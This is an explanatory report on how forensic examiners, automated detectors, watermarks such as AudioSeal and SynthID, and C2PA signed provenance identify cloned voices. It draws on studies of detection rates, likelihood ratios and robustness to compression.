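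## Can examiners and detectors recognise a clone that listeners miss?

Someone who claims a recording contains a clone of their voice will probably need an expert. A forensic voice examiner has trained ears and speaker recognition software, and a detector may pick up acoustic cues that nobody can hear. Both have done better than ordinary listeners in tests. But either can miss a good clone, and speaker recognition software may even treat the clone's likeness to the real person as evidence that the person spoke.

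### What two examiners heard

Malinka and colleagues tested two of the three people who routinely did forensic voice comparison in the Czech Republic at the time. The two examiners judged the English recordings that the 82 ordinary listeners had heard, plus a matching set from four Czech public figures. They called each of the four sentences in a recording genuine or synthetic and rated their certainty. They had headphones, but no software and no known recording of the speaker.

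| Synthetic sentences detected | English | Czech |
|---|---|---|
| YourTTS, full spoofs | 94% (68 of 72) | 84% (27 of 32) |
| ElevenLabs, full spoofs | 65% (47 of 72) | 63% (20 of 32) |
| YourTTS, partial spoofs | 94% (17 of 18) | 100% (8 of 8) |
| ElevenLabs, partial spoofs | 39% (7 of 18) | 63% (5 of 8) |

Ordinary listeners seem to have caught only about a third of the ElevenLabs sentences in the English full spoofs, so 65% is a clear improvement. Detection also fell in Czech, the language of the examiners' casework, so the foreign language wasn't the only thing that made the newer clones hard to detect.

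The examiners did not always do better than ordinary listeners. On the English partial spoofs made with YourTTS, their F1 score was 0.68, against 0.90 for ordinary listeners. The examiners caught 17 of the 18 synthetic sentences, so their score implies that they also called about 15 of the 54 genuine sentences synthetic.

The combined figures hide a large difference between the two people. These are their Czech results for ElevenLabs clones and for the genuine recordings:

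| Sentences called synthetic | Examiner A | Examiner B |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs full spoofs | 4 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Genuine recordings | 0 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

Examiner A missed most of the modern clones and examiner B rejected most of the genuine speech, but both could hear some difference between the two. Including the partial spoofs, A called 5 of 20 ElevenLabs sentences and 1 of 40 genuine ones synthetic, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3. B called all 20 ElevenLabs sentences and 25 of the 40 genuine ones synthetic. B's perfect hit rate would make d′ infinite, but the usual correction (19.5 hits instead of 20) gives about 1.6. So the examiners differed mainly in how readily they said "synthetic", although four speakers are too few to measure either examiner's sensitivity well.

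Neither examiner gave a wrong answer with high certainty. All 19 of A's errors and 25 of B's 27 came with low certainty. If they had been allowed to decline to answer, as the FBI's examiners were, they would probably have made fewer mistakes and answered far fewer questions.

### The casework test

Examiner A then worked through the 20 Czech recordings much as in a real case. The examiner listened to each one, measured its pitch where possible, and used the laboratory's software to compare it with a separate genuine recording of the same person. The software compares embeddings and returns a likelihood ratio. Examiner A had been told to consider that some recordings might be wholly or partly synthetic.

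| Recordings (four of each kind) | Likelihood ratio | Flagged as possibly synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.1 to 388 | 0 |
| YourTTS, full spoofs | 0.00000009 to 0.97 | 4 |
| ElevenLabs, full spoofs | 0.002, 4.6, 14.9 and 32.7 | 2 |
| YourTTS, partial spoofs | 215 in one case | 4 |
| ElevenLabs, partial spoofs | 6.6 to 85.7 | 1 |

The fully synthetic YourTTS recordings were poor likenesses, so the software treated them as other people's voices. Three of the four ElevenLabs full spoofs had ratios within the range of the genuine recordings. The examiner flagged the one with a ratio of 4.6, but not the ones with 14.9 and 32.7. The 32.7 recording had an average pitch of about 114 hertz, compared with 88 in the reference recording. That is a big difference, but a person's pitch varies between occasions, so it doesn't prove that a recording is synthetic.

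There was nothing wrong with the software's arithmetic. Its likelihood ratios weigh the known speaker only against other people, not against a clone.

The study shows that a clone can get through an examination like this one, but not how often. With two misses in four recordings, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Only one examiner did the casework, with one software product. Examiner B might have flagged all four clones, and perhaps the genuine recordings as well. The clones date from 2024, so examiners may miss more of those made with the services on sale now. Most examiners also don't get a warning that a recording may be synthetic.

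### One synthetic sentence among four

Partial spoofs are harder for this method because the software makes one embedding for the whole recording. Suppose, as an invented example, that each genuine sentence has a similarity of 0.7 to the known speaker and the synthetic one has 0.3, and that the score for the recording is simply the average. Three genuine sentences and one synthetic one then score (3 × 0.7 + 0.3)/4 = 0.6. With the calibration used earlier, log₁₀(LR) = −4 + 10 × score, the results are:

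| Material compared | Score | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A genuine sentence alone | 0.7 | 1,000 |
| The synthetic sentence alone | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The whole recording | 0.6 | 100 |

On its own, the synthetic sentence would be evidence that the suspect didn't speak it, but the other three sentences outweigh it. Real software doesn't average scores this exactly, and a single sentence would need its own calibration because short clips give less stable scores. Still, the high ratios for the partial spoofs fit this explanation. The examiner flagged one YourTTS recording despite its ratio of 215, having noticed an artifact between 13 and 17 seconds.

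Scoring each sentence separately would help with a poor clone, but a synthetic sentence from a good one might score 0.65, and the examiner would see nothing unusual. Comparing parts of the recording with each other may be more useful. In *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes*, Negroni, Salvi and Leonzio (2025) trained a network to judge whether two stretches of audio carry the same traces of the process that made them, whoever is speaking. They tested it mainly on whether two clips came from the same generator, and also on spliced recordings. However, some editing programs re-encode the entire file, which could leave similar traces in every sentence.

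### A third explanation

Forensic voice comparison normally weighs two propositions, that the suspect spoke and that someone else did. Cloning adds a third, that the recording is a clone of the suspect's voice. Wormald, Gibb-Reid and Hughes, in *Forensic phonetic methods in authentic and synthetic sample comparison*, say the question of whether a voice is the known speaker's or a clone is only now emerging in their field.

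If E stands for the examiner's findings, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the suspect spoke:

P(S | E) = p(E | S) P(S) / [p(E | S) P(S) + p(E | O) P(O) + p(E | C) P(C)]

For the choice between the suspect and a clone, this reduces to:

P(S | E) / P(C | E) = [p(E | S) / p(E | C)] × [P(S) / P(C)]

The better the clone, the closer p(E | C) gets to p(E | S), and the closer the first fraction on the right gets to 1. The comparison then barely changes the odds, so they depend mainly on the prior chance of cloning.

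In an invented example, the suspect and another person are equally likely to be the speaker before the examination. Compared with their probability if another person spoke, the findings are 100 times as probable if the suspect spoke and 80 times as probable if the recording is a clone.

| Prior chance of a clone | Suspect spoke | Another person spoke | Clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.5% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
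| 20% | 70.9% | 0.7% | 28.4% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 0.4% | 61.3% |

An examiner who considered only the first two explanations would report a likelihood ratio of 100 in every row, and a court starting from even odds would put the probability that the suspect spoke at 99%. A stronger match wouldn't fix this, because it rules out other people but not a clone. Increasing the ratio from 100 to a million would raise the probability in the middle row only from 70.9% to 71.4%.

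The prior chance of a clone has to come from other evidence in the case. It would be higher if the recording came from an anonymous account, and lower if phone records showed a call from the suspect's phone at the right time. In most cases it is presumably small, and the ordinary comparison remains useful. When it isn't small, the examiner needs findings that are much more probable if the suspect spoke than if the voice is a clone, or the reverse. Detectors and detailed phonetic analysis are two ways to look for such findings.

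### What detectors do

King explains that a detector usually has two parts. One turns the recording into measurements, and the other, called a classifier, learns from examples which combinations of measurements go with synthetic speech. Engineers used to design the measurements by hand, but many detectors now take them from a large neural network that has learned the regularities of human speech from unlabelled recordings. Detectors that combine several measurements and classifiers have done best in recent competitions. A rarer kind of detector learns mainly what genuine speech is like and treats everything else as suspicious, so it depends less on training examples from a particular generator.

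Müller and Choong ran their own detector on the clips in the 2026 listening game. It was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the players. It correctly classified more than 90% of the commercial clips, the group that players found hardest. It was weakest on clips from language models that work with audio codes, at 83.7%, and diffusion models, at 84.7%. The detector in the 2021 game was right 95.5% of the time overall, so on these figures detector accuracy had fallen by only one percentage point.

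These clips may have been relatively easy for the detector. Müller and Choong trained it on public and internal data and took the game's clips from public collections, so the training data may have included speech from some of the same generators. Software can also raise mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. If one call in 1,000 were a clone, and the detector were wrong equally often about genuine and synthetic speech, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

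### Why detectors fail on new fakes

According to King, the best detectors mostly pick up small faults in the waveform, which may have little to do with how natural the speech sounds. For example, one team passed genuine recordings through neural codecs and trained a detector to treat the results as fakes. It then worked well on text-to-speech from an unfamiliar system that used such a codec, evidently because it had learned to find traces of the codec. Such detectors can be very fragile. King cites a study in which some failed on a familiar generator after slight changes, even to the random numbers it used to produce speech.

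A detector can also learn quirks of a dataset. In two widely used collections, genuine clips tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end than synthetic ones. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave their detector a component that used only the lengths of silences. The equal error rate fell from 19.8% to about 12%, but a forger could undo that improvement by lengthening the silences. King describes equally simple tricks that have fooled detectors, such as adding noise or replacing perfect digital silence with the recorded hum of an empty room.

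New fakes might defeat a detector because they are better or because they are unfamiliar. *Harder or Different?* (2024) separates these two effects in a large collection of fakes from 2021 and attributes the drop in performance almost entirely to unfamiliarity. That is fairly good news, because developers can retrain a detector on the new fakes once they have examples.

### Is there a basic limit?

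Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025), in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, argue that retraining can never catch up. A detector has to work for every combination of microphone, room, codec, speaking style, accent and generator. Ten microphones, ten rooms, ten codecs, ten speaking styles, 50 accents and 100 generators would make 50 million combinations, and one new codec would add five million more. Developers can't collect recordings of them all, and a forger only has to find one that the detector handles badly. Berisha and colleagues call the growing gap between the possible combinations and those covered by training data a "coverage debt".

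They support the argument with results from a detector that ranked first of three in an earlier study. That study paired nine sets of genuine speech with more than 160 sets of synthetic speech released from 2019 to 2024. The detector's error rate was fairly low for fakes from 2019 to 2022 but rose sharply for those from 2024. It rose most when the genuine speech came from meetings, interviews or social media, and least when it was read aloud. Berisha and colleagues also describe a 2021 competition in which the best system's error rate fell for 42 days. On day 43, the organisers switched to unfamiliar fakes and codecs, and the error rate jumped above its starting level.

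The problem may not be permanent. The detector may have done badly on fakes from 2024 because nobody had trained it on similar ones. The number of combinations also matters less if a detector can apply what it learns from one codec to another. Speech recognition works well despite the same variety of microphones and accents. Berisha and colleagues reply that speech recognition relies on stable features of human speech, whereas a detector relies on leftover differences that vary between generators and shrink as synthesis improves. This seems right for the small waveform faults that current detectors use, but it is less clear that it applies to everything a detector might measure.

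Their other argument, which doesn't depend on training data, is that as synthetic speech improves, and as noise and compression blur the differences, some genuine and synthetic recordings will have the same measurable properties. No detector can tell those recordings apart. If the two kinds of recording are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is half the overlap between their distributions, so with a 10% overlap even the best possible detector would be wrong 5% of the time.

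Berisha and colleagues don't estimate the size of the overlap, which varies by task. It should be smaller for thirty seconds of speech than for three, because the detector has more evidence. A known recording of the supposed speaker can also reduce it, because the detector then only has to distinguish the clone from one particular person. There is probably a floor, as they claim, but nobody knows how close today's detectors are to it.

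### Comparing a clone with the person it imitates

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Forensic deepfake audio detection using segmental speech features*, tested this idea with measurements that phoneticians already use. They took recordings of six American English speakers, four from YouTube interviews and two from studio-quality collections, and cloned each voice with two commercial services, ElevenLabs and Parrot AI. For each speaker, they fitted one statistical model to the real speech and another to the clones. They then calculated how much more probable each new vowel was under the real-speech model than under the clone model.

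The measure of success was Cllr, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than having no evidence. These are the ranges across speakers:

| Measurement | Four interview speakers | Two studio speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Formants of the vowel in "book" | 0.21–0.31 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Formants averaged over many vowels | 0.66–0.87 | 0.81–0.94 |
| Mel frequency cepstral coefficients | 0.76–0.89 | 0.90–0.92 |
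| Pitch over the whole recording | 0.86–0.91 | 0.96–0.97 |

The clones had roughly the right pitch and overall sound, which help make a voice recognisable, but got some vowels wrong. The vowel in "book" was the most useful for telling the person from the clone for all six speakers, with equal error rates between 4.4% and 15.1%. A person's own vowels also change over time, so the researchers compared real recordings from different sessions, mostly more than three years apart for the interview speakers. These comparisons gave a Cllr between 0.51 and 0.71 for the same vowel, so the sessions were harder to tell apart than the person and the clone. This kind of finding could separate S from C.

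Sun and colleagues' explanation is that systems trained to minimise their average error drift towards the average speaker and lose details of an individual's anatomy and accent. Three of these researchers also worked on the vowel study, so this isn't independent support. The explanation also fits older systems better than newer generative ones.

The interview recordings contained background noise, which can disturb formant measurements, and the clones may have been cleaner. Part of the difference could therefore come from the recordings rather than the vowels, and the weaker results for the studio speakers are consistent with this. The models were also trained and tested on clones from the same services. In a real case, nobody may know which service the forger used, so the examiner would have to clone the suspect with several and hope that they share errors. "Book" vowels are also not very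 common, so a short recording may contain only one or two.

British researchers are now testing such methods on more material. Wormald and her colleagues have recorded 16 speakers with four accents and are using ElevenLabs to clone them by text-to-speech and voice conversion. They plan to convert every speaker's voice into every other's, which would show how much of the source speaker's pronunciation survives. In *Developing a forensic methodology for deepfake audio detection*, Bartle, Boyle and colleagues (2026) describe a project in which London's Metropolitan Police and the University of York will combine phonetic analysis, signal measurements and automatic detectors, and test the methods on new recordings. They note that forensic speech experts still have no established and validated framework for such cases.

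### From a detector's score to evidence

Many detectors report a score such as "97% fake". The score depends on the mix of recordings the detector was trained on, so a court that reads it as the probability that a noisy phone call is fake may be badly misled. A laboratory can calibrate the score, as it would a speaker recognition score, with genuine and cloned recordings that resemble the disputed one. If 60% of those clones and 20% of the genuine recordings score about 97%, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, in favour of synthetic speech.

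This result can go directly into the calculation with three explanations. In the example where a clone had a prior chance of 20%, a ratio of 3 would raise the probability of a clone from 28% to 54% and lower the probability that the suspect spoke from 71% to 45%. This multiplication assumes that the detector and the voice comparison provide independent evidence. If both reacted to the same oddity in a vowel, the calculation would count it twice.

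Calibration works only with suitable recordings. Negroni and colleagues built five small models, each to detect one kind of fault, such as an abrupt drop in loudness. They trained each model on genuine speech and on copies they had damaged in that way, then converted the scores to likelihood ratios and combined them. This lets an examiner explain how much each fault contributed to the result.

Of the four sets of calibration recordings tested, only one gave an acceptable Cllr, 0.64. That set pooled fakes from the same 2019 collection as the test. With the other sets, which included fakes from 2015 and the artificially damaged recordings, Cllr was above 1, so a court would have been better off without the evidence. The number of recordings made little difference, and 50 per type of fake were enough.

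In a criminal case, the laboratory usually can't know whether its calibration clones resemble the forger's, but it can at least match the language, phone line, noise and length of the recording, and test clones from several current services. Malinka and colleagues recommend that examiners without suitable recordings report the origin as inconclusive instead of relying on the raw score. They also recommend keeping the conclusion about origin separate from the likelihood ratio for the speaker, and testing individual segments in case only part of the recording is synthetic. They have not tested this procedure, but it would have prevented the most misleading outcome in their study, a same-speaker result for a clone with no comment on its origin.

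### Do inaudible cues outlast audible ones?

On average, examiners and detectors can currently recognise clones that listeners miss. Müller and Choong's detector outperformed the players by about 26 percentage points, so the clips must have contained cues that most people didn't hear or didn't know how to use. It is much harder to predict how long any particular cue will last.

Negroni and colleagues ran their five models on the 2019 collection and on two collections with newer generators, ASVspoof 5 and SpoofCeleb. The table shows how much higher the average log-likelihood ratio was for synthetic speech than for genuine speech. Zero means that the fault was no more evident in one than in the other:

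| Fault | 2019 collection | ASVspoof 5 | SpoofCeleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops in loudness and blank silences | 1.04 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Errors in phase | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Spectrum too smooth | 0.12 | 0.31 | −0.07 |
| Stray tones | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

People are not very sensitive to phase, the alignment of the waves that make up a sound. Errors in phase also faded, but more slowly than the faults in loudness. The fifth model, which looked for errors in pitch, found hardly any difference even in 2019. The high figure for stray tones in SpoofCeleb comes mostly from two systems with the same vocoder. The genuine recordings in that collection, made outside studios, looked slightly smoother than the fakes, so smoothness would have been a misleading sign of a fake. The collections also differ in how people made the recordings, so the differences in the table don't only reflect progress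 in synthesis.

One reason to expect inaudible cues to last longer is that listeners don't rate speech lower for flaws they can't hear. But vocoders are already trained to fool a second network, which can detect inaudible differences, and a developer could use a published detector in the same way. King expects forgers to get software designed to evade detectors, and thinks misleading a detector will at first be easier than producing a waveform with no detectable faults.

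A forger may not need special software to get past a detector. If the detector catches 83.7% of clips from a generator, and each attempt has the same chance, the forger will need about six attempts on average. This works only if the forger has access to the detector or a similar one, so banks and laboratories have a reason to keep some of their detectors private. But courts need to let the other side test the evidence, so a forensic laboratory can't keep everything secret.

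A Beijing forensic laboratory told 新京报 (the Beijing News) that detection becomes markedly less reliable when the synthetic speech is very good (*声音鉴定专家*, 2026). The laboratory advises some clients not to pay for an analysis, for instance when the recording is only a few seconds long, or when the speech is too good for current methods and there is no other electronic evidence.

A laboratory can run a stored recording through a better detector a year later, whereas a bank clerk has to decide during the call. The later test may help in a trial or an appeal, provided that somebody has kept the original file and compression hasn't removed the cue.

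## How do watermarks and signed provenance work, and where do they fail?

Watermarks and signed provenance are deliberate additions to a recording, unlike the faults that listeners and detectors look for. A watermark is hidden in the sound. Signed provenance is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits, usually stored in the same file as the sound. Either can be lost before the recording reaches a listener.

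### Hiding a pattern in speech

Digital speech is a list of numbers called samples, often 16,000 per second, that trace the sound wave. Spread-spectrum watermarking, one of the classic methods listed in *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024), adds a faint pattern to these numbers. Software uses a secret key to generate a random-looking sequence of +1s and −1s, one for each sample, and then calculates

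marked sample = original sample + a × pattern value

where a is a small number that sets the strength of the mark.

A detector with the same key can regenerate the sequence. It multiplies each sample of the recording by the matching +1 or −1, then averages the results to measure the correlation between the two. In an unmarked recording, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so the average is close to zero. A watermark adds *a* to every product, because (+1) × (+1) and (−1) × (−1) are both 1, and this brings the average close to *a*.

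The speech never cancels completely. The remainder is typically about σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the samples and N is their number. Dividing a by this remainder shows how clearly the mark stands out:

expected score = a√N / σ

Suppose a is 1% of σ. Ten seconds of speech contain 160,000 samples, and the square root of that is 400, so the expected score is 4. A clip four times as long would score 8, and so would a ten-second clip with a mark twice as strong. If the detector reports a mark whenever the score exceeds 4.17, a threshold that about one unmarked clip in 65,536 would pass by luck, it finds real marks this often:

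| Length of clip | Mark at 1% of the speech level | Mark at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.2% | 5% |
| 5 seconds | 9% | 93% |
| 10 seconds | 43% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 seconds | 93% | Over 99.9% |

Doubling *a* also quadruples the mark's energy, which makes the mark easier to hear. Designers can partly avoid this by putting most of the mark where the speech is loud, since people don't notice a faint sound that coincides with a louder one of similar frequency. This effect is called auditory masking.

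*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, a watermark from Meta and its research partners that uses auditory masking. AudioSeal's mark had about 1/400 of the energy of the speech, compared with about 1/6,700 for an older system, WavMark. Although AudioSeal's mark was stronger, listeners gave the two systems similar ratings for sound quality, with 77 out of 100 for AudioSeal and 72 for WavMark. Unmarked speech scored 80.

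Watermarks still involve a trade-off between surviving distortion and preserving sound quality. *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, a 2025 Sony study by Özer, Choi and colleagues, tested four watermarks. Timbre survived distortion best but had the lowest estimated sound quality. After audible but acceptable distortions of speech, its complete message could be recovered 78% of the time, compared with 62% for SilentCipher, which had the highest estimated sound quality.

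### How often does an unmarked clip match by chance?

Many watermarks carry a short message, such as a number that identifies the generator. A 16-bit message has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values. If a decoder returns random bits for unmarked speech, its output will match a particular message once in 65,536 clips on average. A service that screens a million unmarked clips for that message should therefore expect about 15 false matches.

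That is the result for an exact match with a single message at a single position. Other rules give very different results:

| What counts as a match | False matches per million unmarked clips |
|---|---|
| One particular 16-bit message | 15 |
| The same message with up to one wrong bit | 259 |
| Any of 1,000 valid 16-bit messages | 15,259 |
| One 16-bit message at any of 181 starting points | Up to 2,762 |
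| One particular 32-bit message | 0.0002 |

WavMark's decoder has to search for the start of the message because somebody may have cut the beginning off a recording. It moves a one-second window along in steps of 0.05 seconds, which gives 181 starting points in a ten-second clip, and each is another chance for a false match.

Real decoders may not return evenly random bits for unmarked sound, either. San Roman and colleagues point out that developers trained earlier decoders only on marked sound, so their behaviour on unmarked sound depended on the message. A service should therefore measure the false-match rate on a large set of genuine recordings.

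Even a low false-alarm rate can burden a big platform. In an example by San Roman and colleagues, a platform processes a billion clips a day, and its detector wrongly flags one unmarked clip in 1,000. Staff would have to review about a million wrongly flagged clips every day. If the detector also missed half of the marked clips, reviewing the flagged ones would not find them.

### AudioSeal and SynthID

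AudioSeal consists of two neural networks. The first produces a faint waveform to add to the speech, and the second estimates whether the mark is present in each sample. San Roman and colleagues trained them together on 4,500 hours of speech, penalising audible changes and wrong detections.

During training, software replaced random stretches of the marked speech with the unmarked original, silence or another clip, so the second network had to learn where a mark began and ended. The software also added noise and echo and filtered the audio, so that both networks would learn a pattern that survives such changes.

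This makes AudioSeal useful for partial spoofs, as long as the program that generates the false words also watermarks them. San Roman and colleagues watermarked one second of a ten-second clip and tested how accurately each detector located it. They divided the overlap between the flagged and watermarked stretches by the total time the two covered, so a perfect match would score 1. AudioSeal scored 0.99 and WavMark 0.35.

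AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, which is separate from the decision about whether a mark is present. This avoids the problem of the 1,000 valid messages, because a random message doesn't count unless the detector has found a mark. Identifying the source is still harder than finding the mark. When clips had been edited in various ways and could have come from any of 10,000 versions of a generator, AudioSeal identified the right version for 56.4% of them. Of the clips in which it found a mark, it matched 11.8% to the wrong version.

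Google DeepMind's SynthID is a watermark already in use. It began with images, and Google DeepMind (2023) extended it to audio from its music generator Lyria. The software converts the sound into a spectrogram and adds the mark there, and the company says the mark is inaudible. According to PPC Land's *explaining synthid*, Google also marks the speech that Gemini 3.5 Live Translate generates.

Anyone can upload audio to the Gemini app to check for the mark, according to The Batch's *Gemini's Music Generator*. Google's software marks a video's frames and soundtrack separately, so the app can find a mark in, for example, seconds 10 to 20 of the sound and none in the picture. That result would fit a real video with a synthetic voice.

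SynthID identifies content from Google's own models. If the app finds no SynthID mark in a suspicious voice message, the voice could still come from another company's generator.

### What survives compression?

Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, tested AudioSeal, WavMark and a new watermark on 1,000 clips of up to ten seconds. The detectors' thresholds allowed 1% of unmarked clips to pass as marked. These are the shares of marked clips that the detectors found (kbps means thousand bits per second):

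| Change to the recording | AudioSeal | WavMark | New watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| MP3 at 32 kbps | 100% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Opus, a codec for internet calls, at 32 kbps | 100% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Removal of frequencies above 4,000 hertz | 100% | 100% | 69.4% |
| Background noise | 99.9% | 98.3% | 88.5% |
| EnCodec, a neural codec, at 6 kbps | 62.7% | 0.5% | 97.9% |
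| Four other low-bitrate neural codecs | 0.9–2.2% | 0.2–2.2% | 62.6–83.6% |
| Three random neural codecs in a row | 1.8% | 0.1% | 21.9% |

Since 1% of unmarked clips are also detected as marked, a detection rate of about 1% means the mark is effectively gone. AudioSeal and WavMark survived ordinary compression almost perfectly but failed completely with several neural codecs. The new watermark held up better partly because its training included two of the four codecs in the second-to-last row. A service screening millions of clips would need a much stricter threshold, because a 1% error rate produces 10,000 false matches for every million unmarked clips. With a stricter threshold, all these detection rates would be the same or lower.

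Neural codecs damage watermarks so much because they generate a new waveform from their codes, whereas an ordinary codec stores an approximation of the original one. Özer and colleagues argue that watermarks and codecs conflict because watermarks hide information in the parts of a signal that people can't hear, and codecs discard those parts to save data. A perfect codec would therefore remove a perfectly inaudible watermark.

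Their own results fit this argument. Of 20 kinds of distortion, neural compression was the greatest challenge overall, even after they retrained two of the four watermarks on it. It almost always destroyed the complete message. The exception was AudioSeal, whose design is based on EnCodec, when the audio was compressed with EnCodec. AudioSeal then recovered 96% of the individual bits but only 65% of the complete messages, because a single wrong bit spoils a message.

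AudioSeal and WavMark survived the Descript Audio Codec, a neural codec, in Juvela's test but failed in Sony's. Sony's team used a different version of the codec and tried to read the watermark's message, whereas Juvela only checked whether a mark was present and gave WavMark's detector the start of each segment. A claim that a watermark "survives compression" therefore means little unless it specifies the codec, its settings and the task.

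### Marks that are part of the speech

Özer and colleagues' argument applies to marks in the inaudible part of the sound, but a generator can also put a mark in the speech itself. A language model that generates audio codes picks each code at random from several plausible ones. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) describes a watermark that slightly shifts these choices, which leaves a statistical pattern in the speech. A codec can't discard this pattern as easily, because it is partly in what people hear. After eight passes through an unfamiliar low-bitrate codec, the detector still found the mark more than half the time in 12 of 14 combinations of model and codec.

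Such a mark must come from the generator, so it can't protect a genuine recording. Another design, DeltaMark, also survives re-encoding better than the older waveform marks. According to *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), its detector found 89.3% of marks after four passes through EnCodec at 24 kbps, compared with 11.2% for AudioSeal. But it recovered only 24.6% of the complete messages, so it could often detect that a clip was marked without identifying the generator.

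Given these results, it is too early to conclude that codecs will defeat watermarks. But the tests covered only codecs that the researchers chose, and a forger can use one that the watermark's designers never tried.

### Phone calls and re-recording

AudioSeal and WavMark survived the removal of everything above 4,000 hertz, which imitates one effect of a traditional phone line. A real call can also add noise, echo and one or more codecs. *StreamMark* (2026) describes a watermark intended for headsets and online meetings, and reports over 99.89% accuracy after Opus compression and 87.26% after MP3 compression at a very low 8 kbps.

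*Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and marks the genuine caller. During a call, the caller's phone emits sound too high to hear and measures its reflections from the moving mouth and jaw. The phone turns those movements and the speech into a watermark, which an app on the other phone checks. Someone who plays a cloned voice into a phone doesn't produce matching movements.

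The system worked well in some conditions and hardly at all in others. These are the results for codecs used in calls:

| Codec | Genuine calls accepted | Unmarked speech accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 19% |
| G.711, used on traditional phone lines | 98% | 19% |
| Opus at 96 kbps | 97% | 20% |
| G.722, used for higher-quality calls, at 64 kbps | 45% | 6% |
| Opus at 48 kbps | 8% | 50% |
| Speex at 16 kbps | 6% | 1% |

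At 48 kbps the app accepted unmarked speech more often than genuine calls. On a clean connection its false match rate was 19%, which is also a serious problem because each false match lets an unmarked call pass as genuine. The rate was 1% in other tests, for which Hao and colleagues used a different setting.

Attackers who moved their mouths in time with replayed or synthetic speech got past the system in 30–37% of attempts. An attacker using live voice conversion is actually speaking, so the mouth movements are real. Hao and colleagues rely on the delay that conversion adds, but the fastest converter they measured took only 36 milliseconds, and faster ones would weaken this defence.

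Re-recording is also hard for a watermark to survive. If somebody plays a marked clip through a loudspeaker and records it with a phone, the new file has the loudspeaker's distortion, the room's echoes and the phone's noise. *DeAR* (2022) describes a watermark designed for this situation and notes that an earlier method failed because its designers had considered only digital changes. In Juvela's test, room echo alone reduced detection to 81.7% for AudioSeal and 25.4% for the new watermark, while WavMark stayed at 100%, although no system was the most robust to every change.

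### Removal and forgery

A forger may also attack a watermark deliberately, and success depends largely on how much the forger knows. San Roman and colleagues tested attacks on AudioSeal's watermark by forgers with three levels of knowledge. An attacker with a copy of the detector could defeat it while keeping the sound quality high. Attackers who had to build a substitute for the detector badly damaged the speech before they had much success.

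They therefore recommend keeping the detector's internal settings secret. As with a secret deepfake detector in a forensic laboratory, outsiders then can't examine how it reaches its results. A company can let people submit recordings without giving them the software, but those people then depend on the company to stay in business and answer honestly.

In the opposite attack, forgery, someone adds a generator's watermark to a genuine recording. A politician caught on tape could then cite the mark as proof that the tape is fake. A watermark therefore shows that a marking program, or an imitation of one, processed the sound. It is good evidence of synthesis only if outsiders can't easily add it.

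### Signing a file

Cryptographic signatures let anyone check a mark without being able to forge it. The most prominent standard is *Content Credentials*, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It specifies how to store and check signed information about a file.

Suppose that the radio station in the earlier example records the candidate's interview with equipment that follows the standard:

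1. **Capture.** The recorder saves the sound and a list of statements about it, such as the time and the device.
2. **Hash.** Software calculates hash values, the kind of short code that the Delhi court asked for, from the sound and from each statement.
3. **Signature.** The recorder signs these codes with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. A certificate links the matching public key to an organisation.
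4. **Editing.** A producer shortens the interview. The editing program adds a new record, which lists the change and refers to the original, and signs it with its own key.
5. **Verification.** A listener's software recalculates the codes and checks the signatures.

A toy version of RSA, a common signature method, shows why the public key is enough for checking. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the sound is 5. To sign, the recorder raises 5 to the power of 7, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 14 to the power of 3, which gives 2,744, and divide by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches the hash. If somebody has altered the sound and its hash is now 6, the 5 recovered from the signature no longer matches.

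With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private number from the public ones. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to do this for keys that long with an ordinary computer.

Under C2PA, the software also checks when the signature was made and whether the certificate has been withdrawn, and it repeats the process for earlier versions of the file. Replacing "won" with "stole" in the signed interview would invalidate the old signature. The forger could sign the new version with another key, but not with the station's.

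### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact file and these statements about it, but not that the statements are true. If somebody plays a voice clone through a loudspeaker next to the station's recorder, the recorder will sign an accurate recording of synthetic speech. A signature also can't show that an interview was spontaneous or that the speaker told the truth.

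The signer may not be the person who made the recording. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the standard signature comes from the company whose software or hardware created the provenance record. The specification adds a separate way for a person or organisation to sign with their own credential and state their role. That signature could establish that a named reporter takes responsibility for the file, but not whose voice is on it.

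Under C2PA, users see the checked information and decide for themselves how much to trust it. This may be easy for a recording from a well-known broadcaster, but it is harder if the signature belongs to an editing app that anybody can download.

The record can also disappear. A messaging app may drop it when re-encoding a voice message, and anyone who re-records the sound gets a new file without it, so removing a record takes no cryptographic skill. The standard allows a watermark to point to a stored copy of the record, which helps as long as the watermark survives and somebody maintains the store.

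Some designers put the signature into the sound itself. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) reports a test that embedded a signed 49-byte message in each of 1,905 ten-second clips. The message alone takes up 392 bits, compared with AudioSeal's 16. The eight test conditions included MP3 compression and cropping but not compression by a neural codec, the change most likely to destroy the mark.

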